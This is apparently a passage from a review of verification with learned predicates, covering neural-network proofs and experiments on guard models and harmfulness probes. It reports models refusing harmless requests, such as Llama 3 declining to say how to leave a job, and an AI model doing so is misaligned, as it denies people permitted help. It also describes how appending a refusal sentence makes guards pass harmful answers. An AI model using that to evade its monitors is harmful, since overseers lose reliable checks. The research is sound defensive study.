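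Tests that don't need true values are therefore more promising. Skirzyński and colleagues note that some software now asks a language model a fixed set of questions about an agent's next action and applies a rule to the answers. They treat this as a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts. The software's developers could round the answers and count how many decisions change. They could also hold the answers fixed, vary the rest of the input and check that the decision stays the same.

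Findings from an artificial task are also more likely to carry over to such a system if the two share a structure. In another of their experiments, a model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid, which requires 27 conditions to hold at once. When the digits were easy to read, the model judged 97.5% of the conditions correctly and made at least one mistake on 25% of the boards. With blurred digits, it judged 92.3% correctly and made at least one mistake on 59% of the boards. If the mistakes had been independent, about 50% and 89% of the boards would have been affected, so mistakes tended to occur on the same boards. A rule that permits an action only if many learned predicates agree should show the same steep rise in mistakes when each predicate gets slightly worse.

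None of these tasks select inputs by how a model scores them. The bird photographs were neither changed to get past the detector nor chosen because a model had misread them. Leakage and mistakes that are rare in a fixed collection of pictures may therefore be much more common in drafts that an assistant picks for their high scores.

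## Formal verification studies that use neural networks as predicates

Formal verification can cover every image that a camera could produce, not just the photographs in a test, as long as engineers can specify what the system should do with each one. Most proofs about neural networks concern properties that can be stated without defining concepts like "stop sign". One such property is adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change its classification. A proof about stop signs needs a definition of a stop sign, and several groups have used another neural network as that definition.

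Some of the studies below prove only that the system behaves correctly whenever the learned predicate Ĥ is true. The others prove guarantees about the intended property H, but each assumes a particular model of how often and in what way Ĥ is wrong.

### Specification networks

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method. In their example, a driving network *f* receives a camera image *x* and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". It has to decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears. They propose training a second network *g*, which they call a specification network, to recognise stop signs. The property is then

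if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

To prove this for every image, the verifier gives each neuron in both networks a variable for its output and writes an equation that links it to the layer before. For a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, the equation is

*X*ᵥ = max(0, Σ *w* · *X*ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the neurons *u* that feed into neuron *v*, and *w* is the weight of each connection. Both networks receive the same image, so they share their input variables. The verifier then adds the opposite of the property, namely that *g* outputs "yes" and *f* outputs something other than "decelerate", and gives everything to a constraint solver. If no solution exists, the property holds for every image. Any solution contains the pixel values of an image on which the car would break the rule. For the solver, the two networks are simply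 one larger set of equations, and Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to an existing tool called Marabou.

They tried three properties on handwritten digits and German traffic signs:

| Property | Hidden neurons, digits | Result, digits | Hidden neurons, signs | Result, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If *g* detects class *c*, *f* outputs *c* | *f* 30, *g* 30 | Counterexamples, one timeout | *f* 36, *g* 15 | Proved every time |
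| If the image resembles the training data and *f* outputs *c*, *f* is confident | *f* 10, *g* 10 | Counterexamples | *f* 10, *g* 10 | Counterexamples |
| *f* and *g* give nearly the same output | *f* 60, *g* 60 | Counterexamples | *f* 105, *g* 105 | Counterexamples |

Xie and colleagues kept the problem tractable by using tiny networks and sign images of only 16 by 16 pixels. The successful row represents 50 proofs, one for each of five pairs of networks for ten types of sign. They had done nothing in training to make the property hold, and they suspect that it held because of the low resolution. It may also have held because the detectors never output "yes", which would satisfy the rule trivially, as the empty record did for Moon and Varshney's verifier. Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate their detectors were. Running each detector on labelled photographs of its sign would show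 whether it ever outputs "yes".

The second property in the table uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly when the input is unfamiliar. With the autoencoder, the solver's counterexamples looked like digits, which makes them far more useful for debugging than those found without it, which were often random noise and never looked much like digits. But "resembles the training data" is itself a learned predicate, and the property no longer covers images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, which might include a stop sign half covered in snow.

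All these guarantees are about *g*'s labels, which may be wrong. If *g* misses stop signs with graffiti on them, the verified rule doesn't require *f* to brake for those signs. As with any proof about a learned predicate, the remaining risk is the probability of such a miss. False alarms by *g* only make the rule stricter, but they make counterexamples harder to interpret. When *g* detects a stop sign and *f* doesn't brake, either network may be wrong, and a person has to look at the image to decide which.

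### Reference networks from a regulator

To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues want developers to train the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references for everyone. A manufacturer then couldn't pick a lenient detector, and the regulator could test one network far more thoroughly than each company would test its own.

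But manufacturers would then train their cars to pass. Training a car to brake whenever the reference network detects a sign doesn't teach it to brake for signs the reference misses. A sign with an odd sticker, which at present might fool one company's cars and not another's, might then fool all of them. Anyone could also download a published network and search for stickers that defeat it. Keeping the network secret would prevent this, but then manufacturers couldn't run the proof themselves.

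A detector good enough to serve as a legal standard would also need to be much larger than 15 hidden neurons, and larger networks are harder to verify. The proposal therefore works best as a minimum standard, alongside tests on photographs that the regulator keeps private. A car that does not respond to signs that the reference detector finds probably has a fault, but it could still miss real signs after passing.

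### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a detector for every concept takes a lot of labelled data. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) uses CLIP instead, as some concept bottleneck models do. CLIP turns each text and each image into a vector of 512 numbers and compares the vectors' directions. To represent "metallic", the paper averages CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". It then measures the strength of the concept in an image as the similarity between that average and the image's vector.

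Their specification language compares strengths. For example, a developer can write

if the classifier outputs "truck", then wheels > ears

which requires that an image classified as a truck match "wheels" better than "ears". The purpose is to check that the classifier is right for the right reasons.

The study verified ResNet18, an image classifier that was 96.7% accurate on a ten-class dataset. Running a solver over both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder would be very hard, so the study fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the 512 numbers inside the classifier to CLIP's 512 numbers. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. The classifier's last layer is also linear, so verification reduces to a set of linear inequalities that a solver can settle in seconds.

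The proof therefore starts from the classifier's internal numbers rather than from pixels. Mangal and colleagues used boxes to define which values of these numbers the proof covers. For trucks, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value that each of the 512 numbers takes on images classified as trucks. Such a box can contain combinations that no image would produce, and the solver often found violations there. Splitting the class into smaller boxes reduced the violations. Three of the small boxes had none, but each contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but that the properties hold only in small regions.

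Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are sound only relative to the meanings that CLIP supplies, so they checked those meanings statistically. The dataset has human annotations for 18 attributes. They called a concept relevant to a class if annotators had marked it on more than 70% of that class's training images, which for trucks included wheels, metallic and rectangular. Pairing relevant with irrelevant concepts gave 522 comparisons, such as wheels > wings for trucks. On test images of trucks, the comparisons held consistently, except those involving the concept "text". They then tried to verify only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

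This check catches gross errors but would miss many cases of wrong grounding. Suppose the "wheels" score tracks roads. Most photographs of trucks show a road and few photographs of birds do, so wheels > wings would still hold for trucks. A better test would compare trucks whose wheels are visible with trucks whose wheels are hidden behind a wall. The dataset has attribute labels for each image that would help with this test, but Mangal and colleagues consider it an advantage that their check doesn't need them. The earlier experiments, in which CLIP's concept labels differed from human ones, give some reason to want the stricter test. As before, the guarantee is about the label, here a comparison between two of CLIP's scores.

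### Proofs about learned rules

In the examples so far, people write the rule and a network supplies the predicates. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept-based model that also learns its rules. The model predicts a few concepts directly from the image and derives the others using logical rules stored in a readable memory. Each concept can have several rules, and a neural network selects the relevant ones for each image. The model rounds concepts to yes or no before applying the rules.

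Because the rules are ordinary logic, a standard tool can check them against a constraint, such as that a bird with black wings never also has white wings and is never a pigeon. The neural choice between rules is the awkward part, and the check deals with it by allowing every possible choice. Suppose the model has two rules for "white wings":

- no black wings, and a pale belly
- no black wings, and a yellow beak

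Neither rule can make "white wings" true when "black wings" is true, so the constraint holds whichever rule the network chooses, and leakage cannot invalidate the proof. If training added a third rule for "white wings" that required only a pale belly, the tool would find a violation.

Debot and colleagues explain how to do such checks, but their experiments measure accuracy and the effect of human corrections. Such a proof would concern the label. If the model mistakes white wings for black ones, its conclusions will be consistent but wrong. The rule against having both would also still hold if the two concepts were swapped everywhere, much as the labels for the gem and the pickaxe could be swapped.

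### Modelling the predicate's errors

Another group of studies includes the predicate's errors in the system model instead of proving properties of the label. The best-known example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple controller steers accordingly. The property to verify is the physical requirement that the aircraft stay on the pavement.

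Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's true position into five bands and its heading into three, ran the network on images for which they knew the true values, and counted how often it reported each band. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. One row of a simpler table might read:

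| True position | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 94% | 5% | 1% |

At each step of the model, the network's reading is drawn at random from the row for the aircraft's true position. The controller steers according to that reading, and the aircraft moves to a new position. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and standard software can compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the pavement. The model contains no neurons or pixels, so the network's size doesn't affect this computation. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added run-time guards, which analyze the network itself to catch unreliable readings before the controller acts on them.

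This guarantee covers the property itself, not just the network's label for it, under a stated error model. It depends on having enough test images that are representative of what the camera will see. If they all show dry tarmac, the table doesn't apply in the rain. If the network makes no mistakes on 300 images of the left edge, the table lists its error rate there as zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

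The random draws matter even more. Suppose the aircraft leaves the pavement only if the network outputs "right" three times in a row when the aircraft is on the left. With a fresh draw at each step, the probability is one in a million. But successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one error will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If the shadow always lasts for three frames, the probability is about one in a hundred, even though the table is the same.

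Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, took a different approach to the taxiing problem. They trained a network to generate a plausible runway image for any aircraft position and connected it to the steering network, so that a verifier could treat the two as a single network with very few inputs. Their guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce. It doesn't require error rates, but it does assume that the generator models the world well enough.

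### Perception contracts

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) bases its safety proof on a perception contract instead of probabilities. The contract specifies, for each true state, which estimates the controller can safely act on. For an aircraft two metres left of the centreline, it might allow any estimate between one and four metres left, since all of them make the aircraft steer gently right. An estimate of one metre right would break the contract, because the aircraft would then steer further left. Designers prove that the system stays safe as long as every estimate meets the contract, then check on images whether the network's estimates meet it.

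The contract allows harmless errors and needs no assumption about shadows. Astorga and colleagues developed algorithms that learn contracts from a finite set of images, and tested them on a lane-tracking system for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot. The learned contracts also performed well on new images from the running systems.

The proof shows that the property holds if the network's estimates satisfy the contract, and only testing can show how often they do. At ten frames a second, the network makes 36,000 estimates in an hour of driving. If breaches can't be assumed to be independent, keeping the chance of any breach in that hour below 1% requires a breach rate below about one in 3.6 million frames. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 11 million independent test images with no breaches. Not every breach causes an accident, so the risk of an accident is lower, but the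 proof doesn't show by how much.

Confusion matrices and contracts both require the true value of the predicate and a model of what happens after a mistake. For an aircraft, a satellite receiver or a simulator provides the true value, and the physics of steering provides the model. For "harmful", a company would have only human judgements in place of the true value, and no equation for what a reader does after receiving bad advice.

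### Plans with learned safety labels

More recent work applies learned predicates to plans and software agents. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking whether a robot's plan obeys a rule in ordinary language, such as "Yield to pedestrian". A language model writes the plan as a short program, and another language model, the interpreter, judges whether the plan complies and explains why. For training, Yang and colleagues also translate each rule into a logical formula by hand and run a model checker, which tests a plan against the formula by exploring every case.

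Yang and colleagues use the word "safe" in an unusual way, for any plan on which the interpreter and the model checker agree. A plan that drives at pedestrians therefore counts as safe if the interpreter correctly reports that it breaks the rule. The paper states this clearly, but anyone who reads only the label could easily misunderstand it.

A small network learns from 400 such plans to predict agreement. The system accepts the interpreter's verdict if the network predicts agreement and reverses the verdict otherwise. In one example, the interpreter wrongly found that a plan broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The network predicted disagreement, so the system reversed the verdict and gave the plan a 97.1% chance of complying. The model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

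The percentage is based on how often predictions for another 400 plans were correct at a given distance from the typical safe or unsafe case. Yang and colleagues call it a probabilistic guarantee. It concerns the model checker's verdict and assumes that new plans come from the same distribution as those 400. They also tested the system on a walking robot and a drone, neither of which was in its training data. It still predicted compliance correctly at least 90% of the time, but the assumption behind the percentage does not hold in these tests.

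They then used the percentage to improve the planner by training it on plans with high scores. Such selection can concentrate a predicate's mistakes. They measured the result with the model checker rather than the score, and their planners complied about 10 to 20% more often than the alternatives. However, the percentages from the old calibration set may not be accurate for the new planner's output.

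Even the model checker relies on labels being correct. In the example, the plan calls a function named "pedestrian_observed", and the formula requires the robot to send no movement command in the step after a pedestrian appears. If the robot's camera misses somebody, the robot can still hit them while following a plan that satisfies the formula.

### Calibrated checks before an action

Software agents need similar predicates for ordinary office work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn a repeated task, such as filing an expense report, into a program that runs without planning each step again. Some steps change files or settings and make sense only if the computer is in the expected state. Before each of these steps, a vision-language model predicts from the screen whether the action should run now. The system blocks the action if the predicted probability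 that it should not run reaches a threshold set on separate calibration data.

The check was tested on correct programs run from altered starting states, for instance with a document closed or a dialog box in the way. This produced 24 steps that the check should have blocked. One model let 17 through and the other 6. The second model also interrupted more programs that were working properly, in 9.4% to 25% of runs depending on the setting, compared with at most 8.4% for the first.

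A calibrated threshold didn't prevent a high miss rate once conditions changed. The rates are uncertain because there were only 24 cases, and the better model's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. Suh and colleagues measure error rates for the property but claim no formal guarantee. A designer could put such rates into an error model like the one for taxiing, but only for similar changes to the computer's state.

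Another of their results suggests that some of the misses occur because the evidence isn't visible on the screen. They also used a model to find the first step at which a failed program had gone wrong, and it agreed with human annotators in 9 of 10 cases where the evidence was visible and in none of the 6 where it wasn't. A check that relies on screenshots can't be expected to detect that a file on disk is out of date.

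### World models that track their own error

Fixed error rates go out of date when the environment changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that an agent keep updating its estimate of its world model's error. In the paper's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut it has seldom used. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because the robot hasn't yet met the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that accounted for how little data supported the prediction would mark the route as uncertified. The robot could then collect more data or keep to the corridor.

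The proposal builds on existing techniques, including safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it does better than the old one under all of them. Established versions need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems. The paper also notes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed, although it changes when a robot tries something new.

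This is a research agenda without experiments. If somebody built such a system, its guarantee would cover the property under an error model that the agent keeps updating. This would improve on an error table from last year's test images, but the system would still need a reliable way to recognise forklifts, since an agent that mistakes them for shelves could misjudge how wrong its model is.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

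The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop designs of this general kind. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents.

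The programme had three parts: developing languages and software in which experts could write and audit world models and specifications, training AI systems to help produce the models and proofs, and trying the approach on practical problems such as running energy networks. Such a gatekeeper would guarantee the property relative to a world model that people had audited. In an energy network, meters can give the true values of most quantities in the specification, so engineers can measure how wrong the model is.

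## Experiments on what harm classifiers and harmfulness probes respond to

The true harm of a message can't be measured directly, but researchers can learn a lot about a harm classifier by comparing the labels it gives two texts that differ in one respect. If they change something irrelevant to harm, such as a greeting or the name of a religion, the label should stay the same. If they change the harm while keeping the wording as similar as possible, the label should change. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but it shares most of its words with a question about killing a person.

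Such a pair can reveal an error even if nobody has defined harm. If two texts are equally harmful and the classifier flags only one, one of its labels must be wrong. The same is true if only one text is harmful and the classifier gives both the same label. Somebody still has to judge whether the change affected the harm, but that is usually easier than judging whether a single text is harmful.

A single pair shows only an error. If the verdict follows the same irrelevant feature across hundreds of pairs, the classifier is probably using that feature in place of harm, which is wrong grounding. Its output then also leaks information about the feature, but how many bits it leaks depends on how often the feature occurs in ordinary use. None of the experiments below measured that number.

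### From toxicity filters to guard models

Researchers ran early tests of this kind on filters for abusive comments. In 2018, Dixon and others reported that a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", which appeared unusually often in the abusive comments in its training data. In 2019, Sap and others found that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African American English. Annotators had also marked such tweets as offensive more often, so the classifiers had partly learned this pattern from the labels. In 2021, Röttger and others published HateCheck, a suite that tests 29 abilities, such as distinguishing hate speech from a reply that quotes it to condemn it.

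Many chat systems now use guard models, language models fine-tuned to label prompts, answers or both as harmful or harmless. Researchers test guards as well as assistants on XSTest (Röttger and others), which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) applies the same idea to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. It adds three words typical of attacks to each of 113 harmless prompts and counts how many the defences reject. In another test, which joined five harmless questions into one prompt, models fine-tuned to resist attacks increasingly suppressed the later questions. This is wrong grounding, because a question's position has no bearing on whether it is an attack.

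Developers can also train on such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by the guard model's own developers, describes a pool of 155,769 harmless prompts, each matched with a harmful one that has the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. The developers argue that the model can then use only intent to tell the two apart. This claim is too strong, because a difference in intent has to show up in some of the words. If the harmless prompts often mention a school project or a news article, the guard may learn to rely on those mentions instead.

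Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard model that also marks the words in a prompt that explain its verdict. It matched or outperformed much larger guards on three datasets. The marked words can help a reviewer notice when a verdict seems to depend on one alarming term. But the part of the model that marks them was trained on synthetic explanations, so they don't prove what the verdict depends on. Deleting the marked words and checking whether the verdict changes would be a more direct test.

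### A guard that treats refusals as harmless

Tasawong and others (2025) studied keyword bias by filling prompts with words typical of harmful or harmless examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, point out that adding many such words may change what a prompt means, and therefore how harmful it is. They instead added one short sentence that sounded like a refusal to each harmful answer and left the rest intact, so the answer was as harmful as before. As a control, they added neutral sentences, such as a fact about the capital of France.

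The table gives their results for five guards as percentages of 282 harmful answers. An answer counts as flipped if at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Caught before any change | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
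| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Without added text, WildGuard caught about two thirds of the harmful answers. Adding the most effective refusal sentence reversed more than half of those correct verdicts, and adding either of the other two reversed nearly a third. More complete refusals reversed more verdicts, and a fragment containing no refusal reversed none, so WildGuard responded to the meaning of the added text and not just to its presence.

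The training data may explain this. Developers often collect harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without it. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". Its labels therefore fit "harmful" and "harmful and containing no refusal" equally well, much as the emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and "grue". In GuardReasoner's training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

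The two Nemotron guards were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or one derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 harmless answers of more varied kinds, including ones that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. This probably made refusal wording less useful as a sign of harmlessness. But the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added answers caused the difference.

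Feng and colleagues also tested guards with undisclosed training data. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard from Meta, changed its verdict on between 8% and 39% of harmful answers, depending on the dataset and the position of the sentence. In the worst case, the changed verdicts covered about four fifths of the answers it had caught.

Some guards give a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. Feng and colleagues used this verdict to check whether the guards had simply misclassified the harmful answers as refusals, and often they hadn't. When a refusal sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict between 19% and 66% of the time, depending on the guard. In the remaining cases, the guard classified the answer as harmless but not as a refusal.

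They also reduced the effect without retraining by switching off at most 8.6% of each guard's components, which they identified using 300 examples in which the sentence had changed a correct verdict. The average flip rate for seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised real refusals almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the guards used the refusal wording as a shortcut and that most of the shortcut can be removed. But the method requires examples of the shortcut, so it doesn't help with one that nobody has noticed.

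The experiment shows error and wrong grounding, and it also allows a rough calculation of leakage. Suppose half of all harmful answers contained the most effective refusal sentence, and that adding it never helped WildGuard detect harm. WildGuard would then flag 67% of the answers without the sentence and 30% of those with it, so among harmful answers its verdict would carry about 0.1 bits of information about whether the sentence was present. If only one harmful answer in a hundred contained the sentence, this would fall to about 0.004 bits. Someone who added the sentence every time would evade WildGuard equally often in both cases, so a low leakage score on ordinary data wouldn't reveal the danger.

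*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests two other changes, partly to promote its own guard model, LLaDA-Guard. It moves the decisive evidence to different places in a text while adding increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several ordinary guards, which read from left to right and then output a verdict, did much worse when the evidence came early in a long text. The paper also measures how often the prompt changes verdicts that should depend only on the answer. This happened in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard. The paper calls this rate "prompt leakage", though it doesn't measure an amount of information. The changed verdicts show error, because when two verdicts on the same answer conflict, at least one is wrong. Their dependence on the prompt also suggests wrong grounding.

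### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A guard can also judge correctly whether a prompt is harmful but misjudge whether the prompt and its answer together are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-answer pairs from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts were safe, no doubt mostly because the models refused or gave a harmless reply. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 8.5% of the prompts, and all seven did so for only 3.5% of those prompts.

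Suppose a verifier's specification treats an exchange as harmful whenever its prompt is. Even if a classifier detected malicious prompts perfectly, at least 93% of the exchanges it flagged would not be harmful. The paper also tested existing guards that developers had built for prompts or for other definitions of harm. By the paper's labels, at least half of the exchanges they flagged were not harmful, though many of those flags may have been correct about the property the guard was built to detect.

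The percentages depend on one language model that labelled the whole collection, including the test set. Two human annotators checked 1,050 of the pairs, but one was stricter than the other. The seven models are fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the share of harmful answers may differ for larger ones. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a request can be malicious whether or not anybody answers it.

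### Probes for malicious requests

Guard models have to classify text as harmful or harmless from the text itself. Probes might avoid this by reading the judgement of a larger model that has already processed the text. Developers of these probes have often reported near-perfect accuracy, and some took this as a sign that language models represent harmfulness in a form that is easy to read.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined that claim with seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe to separate one dataset of harmless instructions from one dataset of malicious questions, using the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each request. They tested it first on held-out examples from the same two datasets and then on new datasets. These are the results for the three largest models, with BeaverTailsEval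 as the malicious training data:

| Model | Accuracy on the original datasets | Dolly, all harmless | HarmBench, all harmful | AdvBench, all harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

When trained on a different malicious dataset, the probes caught between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, whereas random guessing would have caught about half. The table shows these large errors but not what the probes had learned instead of harmfulness.

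Simple word statistics worked almost as well on the original datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which relies almost entirely on counts of words and short phrases, had an accuracy of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe on the models' first layer, where they have barely begun to process the request, also scored between 94% and 98%. The datasets therefore differ so much on the surface that a probe can tell them apart without detecting harm.

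Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of malicious requests with harmless ones and keep the rest of the wording, so that instructions for making a bomb became instructions for making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these rewritten requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the sentence patterns of the originals, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes misclassified 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned instructional patterns and trigger words.

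The bread test is strong evidence of wrong grounding, since the verdict mostly stayed the same when the harm disappeared. The rephrasing test is weaker evidence, because a probe that recognises only requests written like its malicious training data would accept almost anything else, including the rephrased requests. Testing whether such a probe can still detect harm in new wording would require rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way. The very low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that the probe often can't.

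The models may contain information about harmfulness that the probes don't detect. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on the four datasets tested. But those datasets didn't include the bread-style rewrites or XSTest, so it is unclear whether the models would have passed the tests on which the probes did worst. All the datasets were mainly in English, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of changing the language.

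### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A probe could also give right answers by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't distinguish a harmfulness probe from a refusal probe. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for cases where models refused harmless requests or accepted harmful ones. Llama 3, for instance, refused a harmless request for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". Other models also refused some harmless requests and complied with some harmful ones.

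They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that chat software adds after it. The model processes these closing markers before it starts to answer. Without them, the models refused harmful requests less often. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%, which suggested that the model forms much of its decision to refuse while processing the markers.

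At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and separately for harmless requests that it had accepted. Write μ_R and μ_A for these averages, and *h* for the activations on a new request. The score was

*s* = cos(*h*, μ_R) − cos(*h*, μ_A)

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means that the new request looks more like the refused harmful ones. At the end of the request, harmful requests mostly scored positive even if the model went on to accept them, and harmless ones scored negative even if the model refused them. At the last closing marker, the pattern reversed, and the score followed refusal instead of harm.

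This is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request as a "harmfulness direction", and the same difference at the last marker as a "refusal direction". Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. This doesn't distinguish the two directions, since a model that represented a request as harmful would refuse it too.

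Each request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A model that regards the request as harmful should therefore answer "Certainly", which expresses agreement rather than refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

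Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the request, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question about harm, because it had almost no effect otherwise. Adding the refusal direction there may have just made the word "No" more likely. That would fit their view that the direction represents a superficial habit of refusing, but it makes the opposite results of the two interventions harder to compare. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and the harmfulness score hardly changed. This supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal without using the appended question.

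The experiments are fairly good evidence against one kind of wrong grounding, in which "harmful" means only "I will refuse this". They don't show that the harmfulness direction represents harm in general. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories of harm, where 1 would mean identical directions. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

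The directions for different categories also had different effects. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's direction could make Qwen2 answer "No" to the question about harm every time. The direction for adult content worked equally well, but the one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and the average of all the categories' directions worked 52%. A single probe for "harmful" may therefore measure an average of several properties, and could work well for some kinds of harm and badly for others.

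Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the score, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, it was correct 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But they drew the harmless examples from a pool that included other XSTest prompts, so this wasn't a test on unfamiliar data.

On ToxicChat, a dataset from a different source, the detector did much worse:

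| Detector | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 47.2% | 92.6% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 34.0% | 80.1% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 31.7% | 83.5% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 72.7% | 35.3% |

On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from that dataset, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. The reported results cover only harmful texts, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more texts of every kind. Zhao and colleagues say that the detector can fail on unfamiliar data because its set of examples is narrow. The failures are consistent with wrong grounding, but they don't show which property the detector tracks instead.

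Refusal probably doesn't explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found. They also tested base models, which haven't had the training that teaches chat models to refuse. Probes on base models caught 33% to 47% of AdvBench, and probes on the corresponding chat models caught 34% to 43%. These results would probably have differed more if the probes had mainly been detecting a learned decision to refuse.

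### Leaving whole datasets out of training

A probe trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset can use any difference between the two. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity used 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. They repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, so chance is 50%.

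By this measure, probes transferred much better than the earlier results might suggest. On HarmBench, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of about 81%, whereas the probes of Wang and colleagues on the same model caught at most 29% of that dataset. The experiments used different training data, and AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A probe can rank most harmful requests above harmless ones and still miss them all if its threshold is too high for the new dataset. The near-total failures therefore don't generalize to all probes. But a monitor needs a threshold, and its developers can't adjust it for a kind of attack they haven't seen.

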